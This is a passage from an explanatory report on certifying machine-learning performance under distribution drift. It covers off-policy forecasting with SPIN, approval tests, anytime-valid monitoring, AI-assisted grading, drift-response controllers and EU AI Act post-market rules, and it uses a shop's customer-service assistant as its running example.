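1. Fit the curve and note how far each past estimate lies above or below it.
2. Toss a coin for each episode to decide whether to keep that error or reverse its sign.
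3. Add the errors back to the curve, fit a new curve and make a new forecast.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and see how much the forecasts vary.

Suppose the estimates for five weeks are 71, 69, 72, 75 and 73, and the fitted curve is a straight line. The line rises from 70 in week 1 to 74 in week 5, so the forecast for week 6 is 75. If the coin reverses only week 5's error, that week's estimate becomes 75 instead of 73, and the forecast rises to 76.6. Reversing only week 4's error lowers the forecast from 75 to 73.

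Flipping signs keeps the size of each week's error, so weeks with noisy estimates stay noisy in every version. Simpler formulas assume equal noise in every week. SPIN also divides each forecast's deviation by its own standard error before taking percentiles. Chandak and colleagues prove that the coverage approaches the stated level as the number of episodes grows, provided the assumed type of curve is right. They have no such proof for a short record, and five weeks allow only 32 patterns of signs.

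The result is a confidence interval for expected performance on the future date. The interval doesn't include the noise of a single episode, so an approved insulin policy could be better on average and still work poorly for a patient on a given day.

### The approval test

SPIN divides the logs into search data and test data. It uses the search data to find the candidate policy with the highest lower bound on future performance. It then uses the test data to compute a 97.5% lower bound for the candidate and a 97.5% upper bound for the old policy. It approves the candidate only if the candidate's lower bound exceeds the old policy's upper bound. The chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%. If the candidate fails, the old policy stays in use and SPIN tries again once it has more data.

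The split is necessary because a search over many policies can select one that passed by luck. Suppose the engineer tries 100 policies that are all as good as the old one, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by accident. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. If she picks one policy using the search data and tests only that one on fresh data, the chance is 5%. SPIN doesn't fully maintain the split, because it reuses old test data in later rounds to keep its intervals narrow.

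As with the Atari agents, comparing two separate bounds is stricter than testing the difference, especially if good weeks are good for both policies. If both forecasts have a standard error of 2 points, the new policy needs a lead of 7.8 points to pass when the bounds are compared separately. With a 95% test of the difference, it would need a lead of 2.1 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

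More recent methods estimate the difference directly. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) puts a single lower bound on the improvement over the old policy, and its error rate stayed at or below 5% in more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of supervising AI agents. Its method randomly chooses whether to intervene at each eligible step of a run, for example by reviewing the agent's next action. Researchers can then use the same runs to estimate what different review policies would achieve. In a simulated customer-support task, reviewing several kinds of order-handling action raised the agent's success rate. Neither method forecasts drift, so a company would still have to argue that the difference will last.

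### Results in a simulated recommender

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interest in each product rises and falls with the seasons. The trusted policy was close to the best one for the first episode. They compared SPIN with a similar algorithm whose approval test assumes stationarity and uses the new and trusted policies' average past performance. They ran each method with 1,000 different settings, ten times each, and averaged over all the runs so that the results wouldn't reflect lucky tuning. The horizon was between two and eight episodes.

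A violation means the method used a policy worse than the trusted one. The target violation rate was at most 5%. Improvement is the gain over the trusted policy on a normalized scale.

| | No change | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Violations, stationarity assumed | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Violations, trend forecast but no approval test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
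| Improvement, SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Improvement, stationarity assumed | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

SPIN's violation rate slightly exceeded the target at the two higher speeds. With 10,000 runs per figure, the excess is probably not due to chance. The bootstrap is only approximate for short records, and reusing test data adds some error. Chandak and colleagues also deliberately varied how flexible the fitted curve was, so it often couldn't match the true trend. Even so, SPIN's violation rate was between a quarter and just over half of the rate when stationarity was assumed.

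The third row shows that forecasting the trend isn't enough. Without the approval test, nearly 40% of the choices were worse than the trusted policy whenever conditions changed. Safety meant a smaller improvement when nothing changed, 0.62 for SPIN compared with 0.85 for the simpler method. Under drift, SPIN was safer than the simpler method and also performed better.

### Why slow change did the most harm

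The method that assumed stationarity did worst at the slowest speed of change, with a violation rate of 19.8%. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes past performance fluctuate more, which widens the confidence intervals. The method then rarely approves anything and keeps the trusted policy.

Suppose a new policy was 3 points better than the old one on average over the past year but will be 1 point worse next week. If conditions changed slowly, the average might have a standard error of 1 point. Its 95% lower bound is then $3 - 1.645 \times 1 \approx 1.4$, so the policy passes. If conditions swung quickly, the standard error might be 3 points. The lower bound is then about −1.9, so the policy fails. In both cases the average is 4 points too high as a forecast for next week, but it looks precise only when conditions changed slowly.

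A low drift rate keeps a single test result valid for longer, but it doesn't protect a decision that rests on a long average. The experiment tested only three nonzero speeds and found no violations without change, so the risk must fall again at some speed below the slowest one tested. The violation rate also shows how often a policy was worse, but not by how much. The simpler method improved performance on average even with 19.8% violations.

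### Adjusting insulin doses

The second test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, in an open-source version. Each episode is one day in a virtual patient's life. The policy sets the insulin injection before a meal:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{current glucose} - \text{target glucose}}{CF} + \frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}.$$

$CF$ is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood glucose, and $CR$ is how much food one unit covers. With a glucose level of 180, a target of 120, and a meal of 60 grams, the dose is 8 units if $CF = 30$ and $CR = 10$. If the patient becomes more sensitive to insulin and the correct values of $CF$ and $CR$ rise to 40 and 12, the dose should be 6.5 units, and 8 units could push the patient's glucose dangerously low.

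The trusted policy represented a doctor's initial prescription, whose values were nearly optimal at the start. The patient's body then shifted back and forth between two known states. This is a harder test of SPIN, because glucose responds to these shifts in a complicated way and the performance curve needn't have the shape that SPIN assumes.

SPIN stayed near its 5% target, while the method that assumed stationarity far exceeded it when conditions changed. Both improved treatment by similar amounts on average. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the simpler method sometimes found better doses than SPIN but lost the advantage by also choosing doses worse than the doctor's. An average improvement doesn't help a patient on the days when the new dose is worse, so SPIN has the stronger case here. But both experiments are simulations in which conditions change in a regular cycle, which suits SPIN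 because it fits repeating waves.

### Jumps and recurring patterns

SPIN's guarantee doesn't cover sudden jumps, such as a damaged sensor or an unannounced model update. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) allows for a jump if someone can put an upper limit on its size in advance. Its method, UnO, estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean, so it can also bound the risk of a very bad outcome. Suppose data from one clinic show, with 95% confidence, that a treatment leads to a dangerous day at most 3% of the time. If moving to another clinic changes that probability by at most 2 points, the limit there is 5%. The 2-point limit is an assumption that the first clinic's data can't confirm.

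UnO can also fit a trend to the whole distribution and use the wild bootstrap to put bounds around it. In a simulated recommender with 1,000 past episodes, bounds that ignored drift failed to contain the true distribution for the next episode. The trend-based bounds were more accurate, though they widened as the drift grew.

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, object that a curve fitted to dates alone often extrapolates badly. They instead use recurring features such as the weekday or season. For example, to estimate how a refund policy would perform next December, the shop would give weight to last December's complaints and ignore those from June. A second model estimates whatever has changed between the two Decembers. The method can handle abrupt changes as long as they recur.

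They tested the method on logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, learning policies from one month of data and evaluating them on the next. The outcome was how long people watched a video relative to its length. Their method scored 1.67 on average, compared with 1.39 for a trend-based method and 1.48 for one that ignored time. The 0.28 gap between their method and the trend-based one is weak evidence, because with ten runs and standard deviations of about 0.6 for both, it is roughly one standard error. The scores are also estimates from logs, since nobody deployed the policies. In synthetic tests with little recurring structure, the method did about as well as older ones.

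### Systems that alter their own environment

SPIN also assumes that the system's own actions don't affect how conditions change. At the shop, more generous refunds might lead customers to complain more often, and logs from a policy that rarely gave refunds wouldn't show this. *Position* (2026) points out that deployed systems often face both kinds of change at once, as when a recommender alters its users' tastes while seasons and markets shift for other reasons.

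*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that can walk or run to finish a daily task. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors, which lowers all later rewards. If each day of running lowers them by 1%, then from day 24 a robot that always runs earns less per day than one that always walks, and from day 48 it has earned less in total. On any given day, though, running still earns more than walking would. A method that attributes the decline to outside causes will therefore keep choosing to run.

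The OPEN method applies importance sampling twice. The first reweighting estimates how well the robot would have performed on a given day if it had run. The second corrects for what the robot did the day before, because a log of mostly walking mainly reflects how performance changes when the robot walks. OPEN can then forecast that performance will fall faster once the robot starts running. It assumes that the robot's actions always affect performance in the same way, even as performance changes.

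OPEN generally predicted future performance better than a trend-based method in four simulated settings, including worn motors and air ambulances. It also did better for diabetes treatment, where all the change came from outside causes. Its errors could still be large when conditions changed quickly, because of the double reweighting. OPEN's forecasts have no confidence bound, so it can't replace the approval test.

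An approved change to how a self-driving car drives can invalidate the evidence for that change, because pedestrians react to the car. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) proposes widening the safety margin before each update. Suppose pedestrians have stayed within 1.5 meters of their predicted path in 95% of runs, and the planned change could shift their path by at most 0.2 meters. The car then plans with a margin of 1.7 meters, collects new data and recalculates the margin. The method requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react and an initial policy that is already safe. It worked in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter, but it doesn't allow for pedestrians changing their behavior for other reasons.

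An approval test based on old data can also reject a change that would improve performance. Suppose a recommender's clickbait policy earns 6 with its current users, and a policy of longer articles would earn 5. After a few months of longer articles, users' tastes would adapt and the new policy would earn 9. Researchers call the current policy performatively stable because it is the best choice in the environment it has created, so retraining on its own data would never replace it. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods find such stable policies, and studies how to find the best one instead. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies when mixtures of policies become stable, without assuming a limit on how sharply the environment reacts. Neither paper offers a way to certify a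 change in advance.

### One approval after another

Companies usually approve many changes, and small errors can add up. If each update is allowed to be up to 1 point worse than the version before it, ten updates can lower performance by 10 points without any of them failing its test. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this, but the risk of a mistaken approval still grows with the number of tests. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) studies this gradual decline, known as bio-creep, in medical software.

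Feng's procedure starts with a range of approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have worked well. It can also abstain, in which case the doctor gets no prediction and the procedure incurs a fixed loss. If conditions change by no more than a set amount per period, the average loss stays below that fixed loss plus a chosen margin. This holds even if the changes depend on the software's own past behavior, a case that SPIN's assumptions exclude. In simulations and on real data, the procedure abstained more when performance often dropped and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

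The guarantee covers the average over the whole period, so it could still hold even if a hospital had a bad month. The guarantee also requires correct answers for a sample of patients in every period. For the shop, abstaining would mean passing a complaint to an employee, which costs money but limits the damage while the shop waits for enough evidence to approve the new policy.

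## Testing the claim while the system runs

Forecasts and approvals depend on assumptions about how conditions will change, and these may be false, so a company also has to check its claim after release. The shop has promised that its assistant will answer fewer than 8% of questions wrongly in every week from March through May. If an employee grades 100 randomly chosen answers a week, the shop needs a rule for deciding when a bad sample is strong enough evidence that the assistant's error rate has reached 8%.

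### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

With 100 answers and a true error rate of 8%, the standard error is 2.7 points. An ordinary test at the 5% level therefore raises an alarm at about 13 wrong answers, since $8 + 1.645 \times 2.7 \approx 12.5$. The 5% is the chance of a false alarm in a single test. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the guide to a software package for monitoring AI systems, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in $t$ independent tests:

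$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^t.$$

If an assistant's error rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49% after 13 weeks and 93% after a year. A better assistant would cause fewer false alarms, but the shop doesn't know in advance how good its assistant will be.

Testing all the answers since March together, instead of testing each week's separately, doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated data with a known average and recalculated an ordinary 90% lower bound as the sample grew from 20 to 1,000 cases. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong in about 10% of simulations, as expected. But the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

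The shop could use a stricter level for each test. Splitting 5% equally over 52 weeks leaves about 0.1% per week, which raises the alarm threshold from 13 wrong answers to 17. An equal split also requires the shop to decide in advance how many tests it will run. A shrinking series, such as $5\% \times 6/(\pi^2 i^2)$ for week $i$, removes that requirement. Week 1 then gets 3%, but week 13 gets only 0.02%. Such corrections keep false alarms under control, but in the simulations they made the bounds looser than necessary, because they ignore how much the tests overlap when each one reuses the earlier data.

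### Betting against the claim

An anytime-valid test has a false-alarm rate that holds no matter how often the shop checks the data. The usual way to build one is easiest to understand as a bet.

Imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets all her money on every marked answer. A wrong answer multiplies her money by 1.92, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.92. If 8% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is

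$$0.08 \times 1.92 + 0.92 \times 0.92 = 1.$$

She can't expect to make money as long as the error rate stays at or below 8%. A result called Ville's inequality caps the chance that she ever reaches $1/\delta$ dollars at $\delta$. If the shop raises an alarm when she reaches \$20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if it checks after every answer for years.

If 15 of the 100 answers in a week are wrong, she ends the week with $1.92^{15} \times 0.92^{85}$, or about \$15. That isn't quite enough to raise an alarm, but a second such week would take her to about \$220.

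The multipliers in this example suit an error rate of about 15%. A shop that doesn't know how bad things will get can average over many betting strategies, as GLIDE does to bound the running average, the mean error rate over all readings so far. A gambler who bets with boldness $\beta$, between 0 and 1, has wealth

$$\exp\bigl(\beta S_t - \psi(\beta)V_t\bigr), \qquad \psi(\beta) = -\ln(1-\beta) - \beta.$$

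$S_t$ is the total amount by which the readings exceed the true rates. $V_t$ measures their noise by adding up the squared difference between each reading and the average of the earlier ones. Let $u(V_t)$ be the largest $S_t$ at which the wealth, averaged over all values of $\beta$, stays below $1/\delta$. The lower bound on the true running average is then

$$L_t = \text{measured running average} - \frac{u(V_t)}{t}.$$

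If the shop has marked 1,300 answers by the end of May and found 5% wrong, this bound subtracts about 2 percentage points. An ordinary 95% bound would subtract 1 point, so being able to check at any time roughly doubles the margin.

The shop should enter its answers one at a time. The formula assumes only that each reading lies between 0 and 1, and with $\delta = 5\%$, $u$ never falls below about 4.5. If the shop entered 13 weekly averages instead, the margin would be $4.5/13$, or about 35 points, which is too wide to test a limit of 8%.

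### Comparing live performance with the original test

A company may want to know whether its system has become worse than it was in testing. Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into a test with three steps:

1. Use the original test data to calculate an upper bound $U$ on the original error rate.
2. As labels (right answers) arrive after release, calculate an anytime-valid lower bound $L_t$ on the running average.
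3. Raise an alarm as soon as $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the increase the company has said it will tolerate.

If the running average hasn't risen by more than $\varepsilon$, an alarm is possible only when at least one of the two bounds is wrong. So if each bound has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. The cases have to be independent and the losses within a fixed range, but their distribution can change in any way. If labels arrive late, the alarm comes later but the guarantee still holds.

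The original test has to be large enough to give an upper bound close to the measured error rate. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 labeled cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured rate. If the shop measured 5% with that margin and tolerated an increase of 5 points, it would raise an alarm only when the lower bound on the live error rate exceeded 12.5%. A true live rate of 12% would exceed the tolerated 10%, but it would probably never trigger the alarm, no matter how many live answers the shop marked.

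The shop promised a fixed limit of 8%, so it can skip the first step and raise an alarm when $L_t$ exceeds 8%. An alarm would be strong evidence that the assistant exceeded the limit in at least one week. No alarm would be much weaker evidence that the assistant stayed within it, because the test may have too little data.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tried the method on a simulated classifier that sorts points into two overlapping groups. Their setup implies that it gets about 33% of the rarer group wrong and 6% of the more common one. The rarer group made up a quarter of the original data, which gives an overall error rate of 13%. If an increase of up to 5 percentage points is tolerated, a shift becomes harmful only once the rarer group's share passes about 44%. If that share falls instead, so does the overall error rate.

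They varied the share from 10% to 90% and gave the test 2,000 new cases each time. The test detected harmful shifts more often, and from fewer cases, when it used bounds that adapt to the variance of the scores than when it used bounds that assume the worst possible variance. In another simulation, the share rose from 25% to 85%, by 10 points every 200 cases. The test consistently detected the harmful increase in the running average, even though the data never settled into a new distribution.

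The image experiments show why it helps to measure errors directly. A network trained on clean handwritten digits was given digits that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn over them, or were moved and distorted by a change called "translate". Only "translate" consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, although it arguably looks the least harmful to a person. A monitor based on how different the images looked could easily have missed it.

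The same pattern appeared with fog. The system gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether coverage, the share of photographs whose set contained the right label, was still high enough. Of three levels of fog, only the thickest consistently lowered coverage by more than 5 percentage points. Fog lowered coverage less when they made the label sets larger.

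They also tested a method that bets on whether the data have changed at all. It behaved similarly during a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one, so a company couldn't use its output to decide whether to act. It also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first live case, because it compares new cases only with earlier live ones. For example, a shop would get no warning if its assistant was much worse in a new country from the day it launched there.

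### Good weeks delay the alarm

GLIDE warns that a long stable history makes a monitor of the running average slow to react. Suppose the shop's error rate is 5% for 12 weeks and then jumps to 15%. The running average doesn't pass 8% until the sixth week at the higher rate. If the shop had instead spent 40 weeks at 5%, the average wouldn't pass 8% until the eighteenth, and the margin $u(V_t)/t$ would delay the alarm further. A single very bad week might never cause an alarm, even though the shop promised to stay below 8% every week.

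The gambler has the same problem. After four weeks with 5 wrong answers each, she has lost nearly all her money. If 15 answers a week are wrong from then on, she needs more than eight weeks to reach \$20.

One solution is to start a new gambler with \$1 every Monday and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the target. The gambler who starts when the assistant gets worse will need only about 110 answers. With many gamblers, however, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer limited to 5%, because each new gambler could raise one. Instead, according to a result that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ periods, or 20 weeks with a target of \$20.

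Raising the target to \$100 would lengthen this to at least 100 weeks, but the gambler would then need about 170 answers to detect the decline. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a three-month promise.

### Adding automatic scores to a few human labels

Marking answers by hand is expensive, but an AI grader can score thousands. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two kinds of score, and GLIDE's software implements their method. The estimate for each period is

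$$\hat R = \bar Y + \eta\,\bigl(\bar G_{\text{unmarked}} - \bar G_{\text{marked}}\bigr).$$

$\bar Y$ is the error rate that people find in the answers they mark. $\bar G_{\text{marked}}$ is the error rate that the AI grader finds in those answers, and $\bar G_{\text{unmarked}}$ is the rate it finds in a larger set that nobody has marked. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate depends on the grader.

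Suppose people check 100 answers and find 6 errors, while the AI grader flags 10 of the same 100. The grader also flags 9% of 1,500 other answers. Its lower rate on the larger set suggests that the 100 answers people checked happened to include slightly more bad ones than usual. With $\eta = 1$, the estimated error rate is $6\% + (9\% - 10\%) = 5\%$.

If the marked answers are a random sample, the grader's bias cancels because it affects both of the grader's averages equally. The estimate therefore stays correct on average even if the grader is too strict or the supplier updates it, as long as the same version scores both sets. The estimate doesn't correct for a change in the human reviewers' standards.

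Using the AI grader makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose people would mark 5% of answers wrong, the grader flags 6%, and 4% fall into both groups. With 100 human-marked answers and 1,500 others, the best weight is about 0.6, and the standard error falls from 2.2 percentage points to 1.6. Without the grader, the shop would need about 190 human labels to get the same precision.

A poor grader can delay an alarm. Subtracting one score from another lets the estimate fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the anytime-valid bound has to allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues show that the method helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs the effect of the wider range. They recalculate the weight as data arrive, using only earlier periods, because choosing it from the current period's results could bias the estimate.

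Each time step in the tests provided one human label and 15 unlabeled cases. In one test, a language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The true running average passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 530 with human labels alone, and at about step 500 when automatic scores were added.

The gain depended heavily on the grader. With a fixed weight, the average alarm came at step 528 for the weakest AI grader and step 461 for GPT-4.1, the strongest. Adjusting the weight brought these forward to steps 509 and 450. Even the best result came 170 steps after the running average crossed the limit.

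On images with gradually increasing noise, the true running average crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with both kinds of label and at about step 800 with human labels alone. A method that used no human labels raised no alarm during the test.

These delays would be longer in a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is too high for many certificates. Still, the results support marking a small random sample by hand every week, even if an AI grader scores everything else.

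### Deciding what to do after an alarm

After an alarm, a company still has to decide whether to retrain the system, restore an older version or send cases to people. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) propose Drift2Act, a system that chooses among these responses.

Drift2Act lets a system run normally only while the evidence shows that it is good enough, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas let a system run until the evidence shows that it has become worse. Drift2Act labels a random sample from a recent window of cases and calculates an upper bound on the error rate in that window. If the bound is above the limit, the system abstains on selected cases and passes them to a fallback such as a human reviewer. It also schedules a return to an older version or, if that isn't possible yet, retraining.

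If the bound is below the limit, Drift2Act chooses a milder response. It can do nothing, recalibrate the model's confidence, adapt the model to recent inputs without labels, or request more labels. The choice depends on what kind of drift seems likely. Adapting to recent inputs may help if customers have started writing in a different style. If the shop has changed its refund policy, however, labels are more useful because the old answers are now wrong.

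Each response has a cost in arbitrary units:

| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate | 0.2 |
| Abstain | 0.3 |
| Adapt without labels | 1.0 |
| Restore an older version | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12.0 |
| Request a label | 0.05 per label |

The main tests used tumor images from several hospitals, pictures in different artistic styles, and a set of small photographs with simulated drift. The error limit was 20%, with 95% confidence. The system could request up to 3,000 labels, which arrived 50 steps after each request. It had to wait at least 800 steps between retrainings and 400 between restorations of an older version.

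The paper reports these results for the hospital images. A violation is a time step in which the error rate exceeds the limit, and recovery is the number of steps from the start of the drift until the error rate is within the limit.

| Method | Cost | Violations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
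| Drift2Act without the upper bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

On the artistic images, Drift2Act had one violation and took 88 steps to recover. On the simulated drift, it had none and took 58 steps.

These figures are inconsistent with the paper's definitions. A system with no violations is within the limit at every step, so its recovery time should be 0, not 62. A system that takes 210 steps to recover should have at least 210 violations, not 46. Adapting has a cost of 1 unit per step, so a total cost of 58 would mean that the test lasted only 58 steps, fewer than the 74 this method supposedly took to recover.

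The upper bound has a more serious problem. With $n$ labels, the paper adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\,\delta_t}},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the share of the 5% error allowance that step $t$ receives. It starts at 0.03 and shrinks. The published settings request at most 64 labels at a time, which gives a margin of at least 0.31. Even if all 64 answers were right, the upper bound would be 31%, well above the limit of 20%. The system would have to abstain at every step. The experiments must therefore have used a different formula or more labels than the paper describes, and Lamaakal and colleagues' results can't show how well the published method works.

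The idea could still be useful with a tighter bound. This formula requires the shop to have about 12,700 marked answers to certify a limit of 8% from a measured rate of 5%. It requires so many because it allows for the largest possible variance, but scores with a 5% error rate vary much less. A bound that adapts to the variance would require far fewer marked answers.

A valid upper bound would also apply only to the average error rate over the window. Drift2Act's window contains 1,024 cases and ends 50 steps before the current one. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 50%, the window's average would stay below 20% for about 390 steps.

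### When no labels arrive

When the correct answers aren't available in time, a monitor can look for changes in the inputs or in the model's confidence. Inferring performance from those changes requires an assumption about how they relate to it.

*Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (Elder, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to predict a model's accuracy on unlabeled data, with an interval around the prediction. A separate model estimates the chance that each answer is right, and the average of these chances is the predicted accuracy. Another model, trained on other datasets with known answers and simulated drift from mild to extreme, estimates how wrong that prediction might be.

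They tested the method on 15 tables of data, on subjects such as bank marketing and credit-card defaults. Each time, they trained the second model on 14 tables and tested it on the one left out. They scored the intervals with a cost that penalizes an interval for being too narrow or too wide:

$$\alpha \times \text{shortfall} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{excess}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, an interval that is a point too narrow gets nine times the penalty of one that is a point too wide. For the main accuracy predictor, the average penalty over several values of $\alpha$ was 1.33, compared with 1.77 for the best simpler method. On a second kind of simulated drift, which the method hadn't been trained on, the penalties were 0.97 and 1.15.

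The lower cost is good evidence that learning from simulated drift improves the intervals. It doesn't show how often the intervals contain the true accuracy, which a certificate would have to state. The simulations also changed only the mix of inputs, not how inputs relate to correct answers.

For vision systems, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate accuracy from how often a detector flags unusual images. The detector makes mistakes, so the share of flagged images isn't the true share of unusual ones. Suppose it flags 90% of unusual images and 5% of ordinary ones. If it flags 22% of this week's images, the true share $p$ satisfies

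$$0.90p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.22,$$

which gives $p = 20\%$. If the system is right on 95% of ordinary images and 60% of unusual ones, its estimated accuracy is $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%$. The operator can also attach a cost to each outcome, such as a missed polyp in a medical scan, and calculate the expected harm.

On five datasets, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found these estimates consistently better than relying on an ordinary test score. An error of 10 points would still exceed the shop's limit of 8%. The calculation also requires the accuracy on unusual images, which an operator can know only from earlier examples. If a new camera fault lowers that accuracy from 60% to 20%, the estimate stays at 88% while the true accuracy falls to 80%.

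Other methods try to raise valid alarms without estimating accuracy precisely. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025) uses disagreement between predictive models as a warning sign. It reports few false alarms under harmless shifts, and its tests include a large dataset from internal medicine. Disagreement is a weaker signal if all the models learned the same outdated rule, because they can then agree on a wrong answer.

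*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends anytime-valid monitoring to models that keep adapting to unlabeled data. Its label-free version counts cases in which a stand-in for the error, such as the model's uncertainty, is high. Some of these cases will be false flags, where the model is uncertain but right. The guarantee requires that any increase in the rate of false flags be no larger than the rate of errors the method misses. A company can't check this condition without labels.

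All of these methods can fail when the right answer changes but the question doesn't, as when the shop shortens its refund period. An input detector, a confidence score and a group of models trained on the old policy could all give the same results as before. If a fifth of answers became wrong on the day of the change, a random sample of 20 answers given after it would have a 99% chance of including at least one wrong answer, and an employee who knew the new policy would recognize the mistake.

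## What laws and company rules require after approval

The shop can choose its own limit and response to an alarm because no regulator has to approve a customer-service assistant. Companies that sell medical AI or hiring software have less freedom. Their obligations differ in what they must show at approval, what they must measure afterwards, what triggers a new assessment, and whether anyone must state a forecast, an interval or an expiry date.

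### Consistent performance under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most detailed performance rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or AI inside medical devices. These rules don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 set new start dates, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain systems in employment, education and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

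Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Article 15 of the Act requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The provider also has to state the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use.

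Article 15 of the EU AI Act supplies only part of what a deployment-time claim needs. It gives a metric and a level, and the system's documented purpose roughly gives the population. But there is no confidence level, and the horizon is the system's whole life. Article 15 also doesn't define how far a score may move before it stops being consistent. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in these provisions.

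The Act comes closest to asking for a forecast in its preamble, which calls on providers to declare the "expected level of performance metrics" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). Recitals guide how courts read a law but don't create duties themselves, so a provider could plausibly comply by declaring its latest test result.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to run a monitoring system after launch. The system must actively collect and analyze performance data throughout the product's lifetime so the provider can check whether the product still meets the requirements. The provider writes a monitoring plan in advance as part of the technical documentation. Article 72 sets no sample size, testing frequency or statistical method. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

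Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, certificates from outside assessors last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for Annex III systems. But providers of most Annex III systems can assess their own systems, which produces no certificate. An AI interviewer like micro1's would probably fall into this group if employers in the EU used it. Its conformity assessment would then have no expiry date, even though Zhang and Esposito estimated that its test results stayed valid for about five weeks.

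### When a change requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is a change made after launch that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

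This definition covers only changes to the system. If performance falls because the users or the correct answers have changed, monitoring may reveal a problem that the provider has to correct, but the fall alone doesn't require a new assessment.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, considers some harder cases. Several companies, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the paper's series. In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then also uses it to choose employees for promotion, with new data and video analysis. That is probably a substantial modification. It's less clear whether routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications or a supplier's switch to a newer language model would count. The answer depends largely on which changes were planned for in the original assessment.

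A provider that plans for monthly retraining can avoid twelve new assessments a year, as long as the results stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. How well this protects users depends on how tight those limits are. When a new assessment is needed, general EU product guidance lets a company reuse tests of anything the change didn't affect.

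A planned change to one AI system can still make another perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first system's supplier recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores on a different scale from the one used in its tests, so it may get worse even though it hasn't been changed. Article 72 requires providers to analyze interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but neither system may have undergone a substantial modification.

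### Approving future changes at the FDA

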